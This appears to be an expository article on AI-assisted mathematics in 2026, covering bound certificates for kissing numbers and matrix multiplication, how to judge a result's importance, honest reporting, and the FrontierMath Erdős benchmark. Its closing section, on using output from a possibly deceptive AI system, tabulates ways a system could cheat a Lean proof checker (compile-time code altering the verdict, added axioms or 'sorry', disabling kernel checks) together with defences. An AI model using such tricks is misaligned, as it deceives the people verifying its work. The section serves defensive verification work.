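f(t) = (t + 1)(t + ½)² t² (t − ½) = t⁶ + (3/2)t⁵ + (1/4)t⁴ − (3/8)t³ − (1/8)t².

Between −1 and 1/2, only the last factor can be negative, so f is never positive there. The constant Gegenbauer coefficient, f₀, is the average of f over the sphere. Odd powers of t average to zero, and t², t⁴ and t⁶ average to 1/8, 3/80 and 1/64, so f₀ = 1/64 + 3/320 − 1/64 = 3/320. The other six coefficients are also positive. Since f(1) = 9/4, at most (9/4)/(3/320) = 240 spheres fit.

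A matching arrangement has 112 points with two coordinates equal to 1 or −1 and the rest 0, and 128 points whose coordinates are all ½ or −½, with an even number of minus signs. Doubling the coordinates makes them all integers, so a tester can use the earlier integer program for kissing arrangements, with the sizes changed. Exact checks of the arrangement and the certificate together prove that 240 is optimal. Cohn and Elkies recount that two groups independently used linear programming bounds to solve the problem in 8 and 24 dimensions.

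Finding the best f means solving a linear program, an optimisation problem whose conditions are all linear. A tester doesn't need to trust the solver, because any f with the two properties gives a valid bound.

Bachoc and Vallentin strengthened this method with semidefinite programming, in which some unknowns are matrices that must have no negative eigenvalues. A solver usually returns decimals, so a tester should replace them with fractions that satisfy the equations exactly and then check the eigenvalue condition in exact arithmetic. Otherwise a tiny negative eigenvalue could be a rounding error or a real violation.

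According to *Conic optimization for extremal geometry*, most recent improvements in the upper bounds for kissing numbers come from a semidefinite bound based on triples of points. In 11 dimensions the upper bound is 868. The true maximum could be much lower, because a bound of this kind need not be reachable. In four dimensions, for instance, Oleg Musin had to combine linear programming with geometric arguments to prove that the maximum is 24.

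AI systems can also search for bounds. *Model-Based and Sample-Efficient AI-Assisted Math Discovery in Sphere Packing* (2025) describes a search for semidefinite programs whose optimal values are upper bounds on packing density. Evaluating one candidate can take days, so the method cannot test thousands of candidates the way AlphaEvolve does.

### Formal proofs

A formal proof can also certify a bound. *Lower Bound of 22 for 3×3 Matrix Multiplication over the Integers* (Rudich and Rousseau, 2026) gives a Lean proof of about a million lines. An auditor needs to read only the 1,000 or so lines that define the terms and state the main claims. The auditor then builds the project, checks that it uses only Lean's standard axioms, and runs it through an independent kernel. People designed those 1,000 lines, and Anthropic's Claude wrote the rest of the Lean proof and the search code.

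The theorem covers every program that multiplies 3×3 grids of blocks of any size and uses only integer constants. Both restrictions matter. If the entries commute, Rosowski's method multiplies 3×3 matrices with 21 multiplications, fewer than the proved minimum for blocks. Like a record, a bound certificate is therefore valid only in its own setting.

### Known optimal values and open gaps

| Problem | Best object | Proved limit |
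|---|---|---|
| Cap sets, 6 dimensions | 112 | At most 112 |
| Cap sets, 8 dimensions | 512 | At most 764 |
| 2×2 multiplication | 7 | At least 7 |
| 3×3 multiplication, modulo 2 or with integer coefficients | 23 | At least 23 |
| 3×3 multiplication, complex numbers | 23 | At least 21 |
| 4×4 multiplication, modulo 2 | 47 | At least 34 |
| 4×4 multiplication, complex numbers | 48 | At least 34 |
| Kissing number, 8 dimensions | 240 | At most 240 |
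| Kissing number, 11 dimensions | 604 | At most 868 |

The multiplication figures are for schemes that work on blocks.

Tomar's result modulo 2 also covers integer coefficients, because any integer scheme reduces to one that works modulo 2. A coefficient like ½ can't be reduced this way, so a scheme for 3×3 matrices with 22 multiplications and rational coefficients could still exist, but at least one coefficient would need an even denominator.

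Markus Bläser proved in 2003 that multiplying an n×m matrix by an m×n matrix takes at least 2mn + 2n − m − 2 multiplications when m ≥ n ≥ 3. This formula gives the limit of 34 for 4×4 matrices. For 3×3 matrices it gives 19, which the newer proofs have improved on. Wang's method does not yet work for 4×4 matrices because there are too many restricted problems.

### Decidable in principle

Davis points out that kissing questions are decidable for any specific number of spheres, which means an algorithm could always settle them in finite time. In 11 dimensions, for example, the claim that 869 spheres don't fit is equivalent to the claim that a certain system of equations and inequalities has no solution. The system has 9,559 variables, 11 for each point. Its 869 equations place each point at distance 1 from the origin, and its 377,146 inequalities keep every two points at least 1 apart.

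The current record of 604 is optimal if 605 spheres cannot fit. Whether they fit can be written as a system with 6,655 variables and 182,710 inequalities. The running time of known general algorithms for such systems can grow at least exponentially with the number of variables. If the number of steps only doubled with each variable, the calculation would take more than 10²⁰⁰³ steps.

Proving that nothing better exists can be hard for people even in small cases. Isaac Newton and David Gregory disagreed about whether, in three dimensions, 13 spheres can touch a central one of the same size without overlapping, a question with only 39 variables. Mathematicians did not settle it until 1953, when they proved that Newton was right and the maximum is 12.

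### Unbeaten is not the same as optimal

By 2024, Strassen's record of 49 multiplications for 4×4 matrices and Laderman's record of 23 for 3×3 matrices had both stood for about half a century, so nobody could have predicted from their age which one would be beaten. AlphaEvolve then reached 48 for complex 4×4 matrices, while 23 turned out to be optimal for 3×3 matrices when the coefficients are integers.

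A large number of different solutions is also an unreliable sign that a better one exists. *So Many Ways to Multiply 3×3 Matrices* presents 62,029 essentially different schemes with 23 multiplications. About 70% of them have integer coefficients, and Tomar's theorem shows that no integer scheme can use fewer than 23. The others have fractional coefficients, and nobody knows whether such a scheme could use only 22.

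AlphaEvolve matched the best known result on about 75% of its first set of problems without improving it. Davis notes that some of these problems may have no better solution. A failed search is stronger evidence of this if the search was likely to find a better object had one existed. FunSearch found a 512-point cap set in 4 of 140 runs. At that success rate, someone who initially thought there was a 50% chance that such a set existed should have lowered this only to about 49% after one failed run, and to about 43% after ten.

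Even this calculation assumes that the search can reach a better object if one exists. Testing the search on similar problems with proved optimal values gives some idea of how strongly a failed search suggests that nothing better exists.

### AI-found bounds in 2026

AI systems contributed to several of the year's new lower bounds for matrix multiplication. Tomar used AI tools to plan the proof, find and prove the results, and write the programs and both Lean versions. In *A Structural Proof of the Lower Bound 21 for 3×3 Matrix Multiplication*, Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) credit a system called Qiushi Engine with a proof that relies more on structure than on enumeration. The proof shows that any scheme with 20 multiplications modulo 2 would need three left factors that are invertible matrices but could have at most one.

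*New lower bounds on tensor rank of (n,2,m) matrix multiplication with GPT-6* (2026) studies products of n×2 and 2×m matrices. For n = 3, a simple version of its argument shows that at least 24m/5 multiplications are necessary, and the paper then improves this bound. Hopcroft and Kerr's schemes use 5m multiplications when m is at least 3, so the remaining gap is small.

OpenAI's ten results of August 2026 include upper bounds on the density of sphere packings in high dimensions, the main subject of Miller's complaint about credit. They also include much stronger upper bounds on the size of binary codes, which are sets of strings of 0s and 1s, any two of which differ in at least a given number of places. The packing result concerns density in high dimensions, so it does not by itself lower the upper bound of 868 on the kissing number in 11 dimensions.

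Another of the ten results proved that known examples were the largest possible. Ehrhart's volume conjecture concerns convex bodies whose centre of mass is the only point with whole-number coordinates inside them. In the plane, the triangle with corners (−1, −1), (2, −1) and (−1, 2) is an example with area 4.5, the largest possible. Similar examples exist in every dimension, and OpenAI's model proved that no such body in the same dimension has a larger volume.

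## Judging whether a result matters

A result can be correct, new and provably optimal and still be trivial. For example, the proof that a cap set in the plane has at most four points completely settles the question, but is only an exercise. No program can check whether a result matters, and people who disagree about it often mean different things by "matters".

### Four kinds of importance

A result can matter because people can use it, it answers a question they cared about, its proof contains a new method, or later work builds on it. Each reason requires different evidence, which becomes available at a different time.

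| Kind of importance | Suitable evidence | When it becomes available |
|---|---|---|
| Practical use | A measured gain over what people used before | Often quickly for software, sometimes after decades for pure mathematics |
| An answer people wanted | Papers and problem lists from before the announcement | At once |
| A new method | A specialist's explanation of the main idea, and its use on another problem | After days to years |
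| Later work | Papers that use the result, as opposed to only citing it | After weeks to decades |

AlphaEvolve's work on Google's own computing systems is an example of practical use. Davis lists a 0.7% gain in the use of computing resources, a 1% reduction in Gemini's training time, and speed-ups of 32% and 15% in parts of the computation. He found these impressive, although Google had published too little for him to evaluate them in depth.

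Pure mathematics usually takes longer to become useful, and does so indirectly. CNA's *From solving to ‘digesting’* (2026), a commentary by a mathematician, gives the example of compressed sensing. In the mid-2000s, researchers showed how to reconstruct an image from far fewer samples than people had thought necessary, and MRI scans are now much shorter as a result. Aaronson writes in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that he knows of no direct practical use for any of the results on 372 problems that OpenAI released in October 2026. But he expects that mathematicians who understood the new ideas could do many new things with them, some of practical value. The lack of an application in the first few months is therefore weak evidence that a theorem is useless.

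The best evidence of whether people wanted an answer is older than the solution, because nobody wrote it to promote the solution. But it shouldn't be too old, because interest can fade. Quanta Magazine's *A New Agenda for Low-Dimensional Topology* (2024) describes a meeting to write the third version of Kirby's list, a collection of open problems about deformable shapes. Most problems on the 1978 and 1997 lists were still unsolved, but many had gone out of style. Maggie Miller, one of the new list's editors, wanted problems whose solutions could change the field.

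### 593 spheres instead of 592

AlphaEvolve's kissing arrangement in 11 dimensions is valid and beat the record by one sphere, but Davis doubted that it mattered much. The maximum number of spheres was already known to be between 592 and 868, so one more sphere narrowed that range by 1/276, or 0.36%.

Davis compared AlphaEvolve's result with how Mikhail Ganzhinov reached 592. Ganzhinov's study of highly symmetric arrangements of lines produced records in dimensions 10 (510 spheres), 11 (592) and 14 (1,932). The 11-dimensional case took up one paragraph of a 26-page paper. Davis thought this approach more interesting and more likely to lead to further results than AlphaEvolve's "mathematically more arbitrary" one. He also cited a paper by David de Laat and Nando Leijenhorst as another route to 592, but that paper improved upper bounds, so it doesn't support the comparison.

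Davis acknowledged several points in the result's favour. The kissing problem goes back to Newton, and mathematicians have sometimes been excited by much smaller percentage gains. Terence Tao and two other mathematicians had suggested the problems for AlphaEvolve, so the problems were at least meaningful. Davis also stressed that he was not a mathematician and had not yet seen any expert's reaction.

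The best argument that the result matters is more about AlphaEvolve than about spheres. The same general-purpose system improved the best known results on 13 of the first 50 or so mathematical problems it was tried on, which suggested that it could be useful on many others. The arrangement also showed that 592 was not the limit, and 11 months later AI agents reached 604, which narrowed the original range by 12 out of 276, or 4.3%.

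The arrangement was still a small advance on a respected question in geometry. It left the maximum unknown and provided no idea that people could apply in other dimensions.

### The unit distance conjecture

In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, which proposed a limit on how many pairs among n points in the plane can be one unit apart. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) explains that Erdős got his best arrangement from a square grid.

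A grid works well because some whole numbers are sums of two squares in many ways. If neighbouring grid points are 1 apart, the number of grid points at distance √m from a given point is the number of ways to write m as x² + y², counting signs and order:

- For m = 5, there are 8, all from 1² + 2².
- For m = 65 = 5 × 13, there are 16, from 1² + 8² and 4² + 7².
- For m = 1,105 = 5 × 13 × 17, there are 32, from 4² + 33², 9² + 32², 12² + 31² and 23² + 24².

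Shrinking the grid so that the distance √1,105 becomes 1 gives each point far from the edge 32 neighbours at distance 1. Multiplying m by a new prime of the right kind doubles this number but also requires a larger grid. The number of pairs at distance 1 grows like n to the power 1 + c/log log n, where c is a constant. This exponent approaches 1 as n grows. Erdős conjectured that, for every fixed δ > 0, every arrangement of n points has fewer than n^(1+δ) such pairs once n is large enough.

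The model found arrangements that exceed n^(1+δ) for some fixed δ and arbitrarily large n. They use algebraic number theory to replace the grid's whole-number coordinates with numbers from larger number systems.

Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* (2026) reports that Noga Alon, a mathematician at Princeton, called the question "arguably the best known problem" in discrete geometry, which is good evidence that people wanted the answer. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) calls the disproof the first historically significant proof by an AI model. It credits the model with using ideas from a distant field that nobody had successfully applied to this problem.

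Alon, Thomas Bloom, Tim Gowers and six other mathematicians then wrote a shorter version of the proof, checked it themselves and published it with their reflections. Bloom also used the result in *The sum-product conjecture is false for real numbers* (2026), which he and three others wrote before the end of May.

That conjecture compares the number of different sums and different products formed from a set of numbers. The set {1, 2, 3, 4} has 7 different sums of two elements and 9 different products, if an element may be paired with itself. The set {1, 2, 4, 8} has 10 sums and 7 products. According to the conjecture, at least one of these counts must be close to n² for a large set of n numbers. The refutation means that for some fixed ε > 0, there are arbitrarily large sets of n real numbers with fewer than n^(2−ε) sums and fewer than n^(2−ε) products.

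Other papers followed within about two months:

- *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem* (2026), by Will Sawin, gives an explicit exponent that improves on the model's result.
- *Split primes and the Elekes-Rónyai problem* (2026), from June, takes up a different problem.
- *The sharp exponent for the minimal distance problem* (2026), from July, moves an older construction into the larger number systems.
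- *The Minkowski grid has robustly many repeated distances* (2026), also from July, studies repeated distances further.

Mathematicians were using related techniques to prove other theorems, which is much stronger evidence that the result matters than a list of citations. The main reservation is that Melanie Wood, one of the nine mathematicians, complained about uncredited ideas. If she is right, the model deserves less credit for the method, but the conjecture is still false and the later theorems still hold.

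### Scales of significance

*Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) proposes five levels of significance and uses them to rate its own results, which come from Google's research agent Aletheia and related models.

| Level | Criterion | Their own results |
|---|---|---|
| 0. Negligible novelty | Suitable for an olympiad or as an exercise for PhD students | Erdős problems 652, 654, 935 and 1040 |
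| 1. Minor novelty | New, but below the standard of a research paper | Erdős problem 1051 |
| 2. Publication grade | Publishable in a research journal in good standing | Five papers |
| 3. Major advance | Published in one of the top five general mathematics journals | None |
| 4. Landmark breakthrough | Of generational importance, like the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem | None |

Feng and colleagues use a separate scale for how much of the work the AI did. Of the five papers at level 2, they rate one as essentially autonomous, two as collaborations and two as mainly human work. The autonomous one calculates eigenweights, which are constants in arithmetic geometry.

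Their placings show that a result can be new and still have little significance. All four of the apparently new answers to Erdős problems are at level 0 or 1, even though the problems had been open for decades. Feng and colleagues conclude that many such problems had stayed open "out of obscurity rather than difficulty".

The scale is deliberately coarse because finer distinctions would provoke disputes. Level 2 covers the vast majority of professional papers, from very minor to extremely influential ones. Level 3 depends on journals, whose review typically takes more than a year, so assigning it to a recent result can only be a forecast. Feng and colleagues also insist that only experts in the relevant field can assign a level.

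Epoch AI rates the open problems in its collection, rather than the results, as "moderately interesting", "solid result", "major advance" or "breakthrough". A rating given before anyone has a solution can't be influenced by publicity around the solution, but it can't take into account whether the eventual proof contains a useful idea. According to an August 2026 comment on Understanding AI, AI systems had solved 3 out of 50 problems, mostly less interesting ones.

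ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026) ranks problems by having AI models compare them in pairs. Its definition of importance includes centrality, fame, reach across fields and practical impact, so a high rank doesn't show which kind of importance a problem has.

### Counting solved problems

To measure progress across all of mathematics, *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the 100 most-mentioned problems, 32 had been resolved in the previous six months, during the wave of AI results. That was more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025 combined, and the earlier record for a single year was four.

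djbinder also used the ranking to test the idea that AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples, and found no support for it. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

Counting mentions has a clear advantage. Most of the papers are older than the solutions, so they show what mathematicians were interested in beforehand. But the measure can miss several things:

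- **The reason for the mention.** One paper may depend on a conjecture for its main theorem, while another names it only in the introduction.
- **The size of the field.** A central problem in a small field gets fewer mentions than a minor one in a large field.
- **Problems without a standard name.** A search finds these less easily, and it can't find questions that nobody has asked yet.
- **The value of the proof.** Mentions from before a solution contain no information about the method that eventually worked.

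A count also depends on what qualifies as solved. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) reports at least 372 solved problems in OpenAI's October release. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), OpenAI described 63% of the problems, or about 234, as fully solved, and had solved special cases of another 27%. The results include 90 problems from the ProofAtlas top 500. Leech and colleagues regard at least three as worthy of a Fields Medal, one of the highest awards in mathematics. A count greatly understates the importance of these three because it gives every problem the same weight.

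OpenAI had posed about 4,000 problems and reported results on roughly 9% of them. It did not publish data on the failures, so outsiders can't tell whether the model solved a typical selection or mainly the easier problems.

For *The Gold Rush in AI4Math*, Jin, Ke and Sui (2026) had an AI model read 32,944 mathematics preprints posted between 1 March and 20 August 2026. The model found 717 records of named open problems in papers that disclosed a substantive mathematical contribution by AI. Of these, 510 were labelled as fully resolved, based on the descriptions in the papers themselves.

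Many of these problems are also fairly recent. Of the 329 records that give a year for the problem, only 92 are from before 2000. Disproofs make up 181 of the 510 resolved records, or 35%, while counterexamples make up 21% of the results in OpenAI's release, close to djbinder's figure for the most-mentioned problems. So the kinds of success AI has seem to depend on which problems one counts.

### Age, fame, length and numerical gain

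People who can't judge a proof often rely on features that are easier to see. Four such features are common in announcements, and all have serious exceptions.

**The age of a problem** is informative only if people kept trying to solve it. Erdős problem 397 dates from 1980, but a variant appeared on a selection test for high school students in 2012. The unit distance conjecture dates from 1946, and a whole field knew about it. An announcement could have described either problem as open for decades.

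**A famous name** is even weaker evidence that a result matters when that person posed thousands of problems. Erdős posed both the unit distance problem and problem 652, whose solution Feng and colleagues place at level 0. Anyone who announces a solution to "an Erdős problem" should say which one it is and who had worked on it.

**The length of a proof** is a poor guide to its importance. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis concerns the zeros of a function closely tied to the prime numbers, and it had been open for 167 years. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (2026), the proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean. But the Lean proof of a lower bound for 3×3 matrix multiplication is also long, at a million lines, and settles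 a much narrower question. Alpöge's earlier counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture is important and fits on three lines.

That counterexample is also a good reason not to treat an easy result as a minor one. The mathematician Geordie Williamson compares it with another of Alpöge's results, as Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Μαθηματικά και τεχνητή νοημοσύνη* (2026) reports. The Jacobian counterexample was shorter and simpler, but it taught people more. Mathematicians quickly understood it, and it showed that they had been approaching the problem in the wrong way. The other result, a month later, was enormous progress on Hadamard matrices, which are square grids of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their positions, but it did not show how anyone had reached it.

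The significance rating of a minor proof can also need revision once somebody has tried to generalise the proof. Aletheia's solution to Erdős problem 1051 is only at level 1 by itself. The original question concerns sums built from products of two neighbouring terms of a sequence. People and AI models extended the argument to products of any fixed number of neighbouring terms, then allowed different powers of the terms, and finally weakened the condition on how fast the sequence must grow. This work produced a research paper at level 2.

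**The size of a numerical gain** matters less than whether it crosses a limit that people cared about. One of OpenAI's October results concerns the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into waves. The standard fast method for n numbers takes a number of steps proportional to n log n, and the new method replaces log n with (log n)^0.9999999999999. Even for a trillion numbers, this would save less than one part in a billion of the steps, assuming the new method required no extra work. Aaronson doesn't expect anyone to use it soon. But it shows that n log n is not the limit, which no improvement in the constant factor could have done.

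The same applies to unit distances, where any fixed δ above zero, however small, refutes the conjecture. Going from 592 to 593 spheres crossed no comparable threshold, because nobody had a special reason to think 592 was the maximum.

### The Fields medallists' declaration

Twenty-five Fields Medal winners, including Tao, object to judging progress by counting solved problems. In a declaration published on 11 September 2026, which Tao (2026) also posted as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, they argue that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for the real goal, conceptual understanding.

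A proxy is something people measure because it usually goes along with what they want. According to the declaration, solving a famous problem was such a proxy, because it used to be a sure sign of new insights. Mathematicians would then discuss the proof, simplify it and connect it to other work, ideally until it could go into a student textbook. AI companies now use the same problems as benchmarks and often rush to announce solutions without isolating the new ideas or citing earlier work properly. The signatories fear that mass-producing true-or-false answers "could destroy fertile ground" that would otherwise have produced new ideas.

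The declaration came three days after OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow. Hindustan Times' *Top mathematicians are outraged by OpenAI’s methods* (2026) says the 166-page paper contains little of the explanation that mathematicians usually provide. Hugo Duminil-Copin, a signatory, compared such a solution to being airdropped on the summit of Mount Everest instead of climbing it.

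In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, Gowers (2026) agrees that people learn a lot from working on a problem, even if they fail. At about 11, he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem for cubes and wrote down the differences between neighbouring cubes. For 0, 1, 8, 27 and 64, these are 1, 7, 19 and 37. The differences between those are 6, 12 and 18, and the next differences are all 6. He discovered that taking differences of nth powers repeatedly always leads to a constant sequence of n!. This did not prove the theorem, but it helped him understand polynomials when he later studied them. He would have missed this if he had been given the answer.

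Gowers rejects the idea that understanding must be everyone's main goal, so he did not sign. Some mathematicians solve problems in order to understand things, while others seek understanding in order to solve problems, and he considers both attitudes legitimate. He thinks a solution to a famous problem can be valuable in itself to many mathematicians, including himself.

In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), Timothy Nguyen, a researcher at Google DeepMind, argues that understanding has always been selective. Mathematicians routinely use theorems they haven't fully understood, and the classification of finite simple groups is too long for any one person to absorb fully. He considers a machine-checked theorem a useful tool even if nobody understands it. M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich, accepts that understanding is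 the goal but points out that universities and journals have long rewarded the number of papers and results. He thinks mathematicians should change these incentives instead of blaming machines for being good at what the incentives reward.

Recent cases support parts of both positions. Bryna Kra, a former president of the American Mathematical Society, finds that the AI proofs she has examined "bury the ideas themselves", as Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος reports in Greek. But Feng and colleagues describe three mathematicians who replaced their own proof about one family of eigenweights with an AI proof they preferred. The unit distance proof needed rewriting, but people were using related ideas within days. An AI solution can therefore contain insight, but its being correct is no longer enough reason to assume that it does.

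The Riemann hypothesis shows why the answer and the method need separate judgements. Mathematicians had expected the hypothesis to be true, and many published theorems assume it, so the proof secured a large body of work at once. Tao had explained in March that people prized the problem partly because they expected its solution to require a new type of mathematics or a new connection between fields. It is harder to tell whether this proof provides either. The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (2026) quotes Maksym Radziwiłł, a mathematician at New York University, as saying that the proof does not answer the question "why?" at all. James Maynard, another of the declaration's signatories, thought it could rank among the greatest mathematical results once people properly understand it.

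## Reporting and relying on a result that is only partly checked

An exact check can take seconds, a search for earlier solutions can take weeks, and mathematicians may need years to decide how much a result matters. Most announcements therefore come out while some of their claims are still unchecked. They can still be accurate if their writers word each claim to match the evidence so far.

### Matching the wording to the evidence

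| Evidence so far | Wording it supports |
|---|---|
| The object passes an exact check | "This is a cap set of 512 points." |
| The object passes only a check with rounding | "These decimals are close to a packing. The largest overlap is 10⁻¹²." |
| Lean accepts a proof, but no specialist has reviewed the statement | "We have a formal proof of the attached statement, which we believe matches the original question." |
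| The value beats the entry in one catalogue | "This beats the value that the catalogue listed on 1 May." |
| A search found no earlier solution | "We found no earlier solution in these places by this date." |
| Long searches found nothing better | "We do not know whether this is optimal. The best proved limit is 764." |
| No specialist has commented | No claim about importance |

Feng and colleagues qualify their claims about the Erdős problems. They write that Aletheia found the first correct solutions "as far as we can tell", and they call their classification "at best, an upper bound on novelty". The number of solutions classed as new may fall if people find earlier ones, but it cannot rise, because a solution already in print cannot become new.

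A formal proof may cover only part of what an argument seems to show. Erdős problem 74 concerns infinite graphs in which any n vertices can be coloured with two colours after deleting at most f(n) edges. Erdős and two co-authors suspected that such a graph could need infinitely many colours, however slowly f grows. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, disproved this in Lean by showing that for some f that grows without limit, three colours are always enough. Adamczewski and Bloom add only that the argument "appears" to work when f(n) is about log n / log log n, because the formal proof does not include this estimate.

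Problem 1 concerns sets of n whole numbers whose subsets all have different sums, such as {3, 5, 6, 7}. Erdős asked whether the largest number must always be at least some fixed share of 2ⁿ. Astra proved that the share can be as small as one likes, but the proof does not yet show how large n has to be for a given share. A report can accurately say that an AI system proved such sets exist, but saying that it "found" them would suggest that somebody has one to test.

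### An announcement rewritten

The AlphaEvolve white paper's sentence about 4×4 matrices is a useful example because most of it is true. The table compares each clause with what later checks showed.

| Original claim | Problem | Rewritten claim |
|---|---|---|
| A procedure multiplies 4×4 complex matrices with 48 multiplications | Readers cannot tell how anyone checked it | "Our scheme uses 48 multiplications and also works on blocks. All 4,096 equations hold exactly, and the coefficients are public." |
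| "First" | Kaporin had announced a numerical scheme with 48 in 2024 | "We know of no earlier scheme with exact coefficients. Kaporin announced a numerical one in 2024." |
| "Improvement … over Strassen's algorithm" | Fewer multiplications need not mean a faster program | "It uses one multiplication fewer than Strassen's method. We have not compared running times." |
| "After 56 years" | This suggests 56 years of steady effort | "Strassen published his method in 1969." |
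| "In this setting" | The setting needs an explanation | "If the entries commute, 46 multiplications are enough. Modulo 2, 47 are enough, even on blocks." |
| Nothing about optimality | Readers may assume that 48 is the minimum | "We do not know whether 47 is possible. The best proved lower bound is 34." |

The announcement should also describe the literature search. Here is an example with invented details: "Between 1 and 9 May 2025, two of us searched the University of Lille's catalogue, papers that cite Strassen's 1969 article, and the web. We used the terms 'Brent equations', 'tensor rank' and 'bilinear complexity', in English and Russian. We also asked one specialist. The closest result we found was Kaporin's." A reader who knows of a relevant thesis in French can see that this search would have missed it.

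A headline is too short to include all this, but it can still be accurate, as in "AI finds a way to multiply 4×4 matrices with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Strassen's method".

### What to publish

| Item | What it lets a reader check |
|---|---|
| The object, as raw data | Whether it has the stated property |
| The test program | Which definition the finders used, and whether their test has errors |
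| Every problem attempted | How often the system succeeds |
| The cost, including failed runs | Whether success took one attempt or thousands |
| The human input, with prompts and raw outputs | Who contributed the main ideas |
| The search record | Where nobody has looked for an earlier solution |

Davis complained in June 2025 that the AlphaEvolve team had left out much of this, including the more than 37 problems on which the system did not improve the record. The team explained in its online notes that, "to avoid clutter", it had excluded results that only matched the record. Davis wanted to know, for instance, whether the team had tried the kissing problem only in 11 dimensions, where the gap between the bounds is especially large. Improving the record in the only dimension tried would suggest a more capable system than trying twenty dimensions and improving it in one.

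Davis also asked how much human time and computation the team had spent, and how many settings it had tried, on both failures and successes. AlphaEvolve has many adjustable settings, so without this information a reader can't tell how well it works when no expert tunes it.

OpenAI disclosed more about its October 2026 results, including how many problems it had tried, but not its data on the failures. In *AI #189*, thezvi reports an average budget of three hours of "Pro-level" computation per question.

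### FrontierMath Erdős

Adamczewski and Bloom name five shortcomings in the evidence that AI systems can solve open problems. The first four come from a 2026 lecture by Tao.

1. **Reporting bias.** Developers announce successes but not failures, so announced solutions are "a numerator without a denominator".
2. **Costs.** Developers often do not disclose the number of attempts or the computation.
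3. **Human scaffolding.** Mathematicians may have guided the system to an unknown degree.
4. **Contamination.** Part of a solution may already have been in the literature, and so in the training data.
5. **Comparison across models.** Different models rarely try the same problems under the same conditions.

Their benchmark, FrontierMath Erdős, fixes the problems and the budget in advance. From the 652 problems still open on his website, Bloom chose the 68 conjectures he considered most interesting and difficult. An AI system gets one attempt at each, with $300 of computation and 72 hours of working time. It must prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean without human help or internet access, but it can consult an offline collection of 476,000 mathematics papers from 2022 or earlier.

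A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems (3%). It disproved problem 74 for $218 and proved problem 126, about prime factors of sums, for $247. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

Astra also disproved problem 1 during this run, but Adamczewski and Bloom did not count the disproof. They had measured Astra's spending at another model's prices, which were about half of Astra's, so each attempt had a larger budget than they intended. At the correct prices, the disproof cost $405.

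They separately report further attempts with larger budgets and other settings. Across all attempts, Astra solved five of the 68 conjectures at a total cost of over $220,000, or more than $44,000 for each problem solved. Its cheapest success, on problem 74, cost $47. Announcing only that AI had solved an open Erdős problem for $47 would be truthful but would leave out the cost of the other attempts.

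A system that solves 3% of such problems on average would still score zero out of 68 about 13% of the time, so a single score of zero is weak evidence that a model is worse than Astra. The extra attempts do show that Astra's two successes were not luck, since it solved problem 74 in all six attempts and problem 126 in all four, each time for less than $300.

A score of zero means only that a model produced no accepted Lean proof within the budget. The model may still have found a correct argument that it could not formalise. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (Epoch AI, 2026) gives the example of the unit distance conjecture, whose disproof took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language and 1.2 million lines in Lean, mainly because Lean's library lacked a deep theorem that the paper could cite. Epoch AI also says that 18 of the formal statements have passed only an initial review and may contain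 errors.

Choosing open problems only partly addresses the fourth shortcoming. A model can't have memorised a solution that nobody had published, but its proof may still combine published ideas.

### Recording who did what

To document human input, Feng and colleagues propose "human-AI interaction cards". A card lists, in order, what people asked or contributed and what the AI system returned, with a link to the raw prompts and outputs. The card for a paper about independent sets in graphs has three stages:

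1. The mathematicians ask about an inequality, and Gemini Deep Think returns a fully correct solution.
2. They ask for a harder extension, and Aletheia returns an outline of a proof with the crucial ideas.
3. They work out the details and devise simpler proofs.

The system contributed more to this paper than "mathematicians use AI assistant" would suggest, but less than "AI proves new theorem" would. Feng and colleagues warn that mathematicians, like AI companies, have an incentive to exaggerate, because they get more publicity if they overstate how much AI contributed to their work.

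A card for a successful project doesn't show how many other projects failed. Three of the papers by Feng and colleagues came from unexpected successes in a wider test on research problems, and the AI systems made no progress by themselves on most of those problems. Feng and colleagues state this in the text of the papers, but a reader who saw only the cards would not know it. The cards can therefore supplement a list of attempted problems but can't replace it.

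The first round of First Proof shows what happens without such records. According to Feng and colleagues, OpenAI announced "highly likely" solutions to six of the ten problems and acknowledged human guidance but did not say what it was. One of the six soon turned out to be flawed. For Aletheia's own six solutions, Feng and colleagues list how many experts judged each one correct, including one that only five of seven experts accepted.

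### Using the output of an untrusted system

Disclosure helps only if the people disclosing are honest. Exact checking does not depend on honesty, which makes it interesting for AI safety. Researchers in that field worry that a capable system might pursue goals its developers did not intend, and hide this. The argument for using such a system's output anyway has three conditions:

1. People state the property they want, independently of the system.
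2. The test never accepts an object that lacks the property.
3. The system can influence the verdict only through the object it submits.

If all three hold, every accepted object has the property, so an accepted cap set is valid even if the system that found it was deceptive.

The third condition is harder to meet for proofs than for lists of numbers, because a Lean file can contain code that runs during compilation. Adamczewski and Bloom's tool Comparator, which checks that the statement is unchanged, also guards against other kinds of cheating:

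| Possible trick | Defence |
|---|---|
| Include code that tries to change the verdict during compilation | Compile the file in a sandbox with restricted access, and decide the verdict outside it |
| Assume the result as an axiom, or leave a gap marked "sorry" | Allow only Lean's three standard axioms |
| Switch off the kernel's checks during compilation | Run the whole proof through the kernel again |

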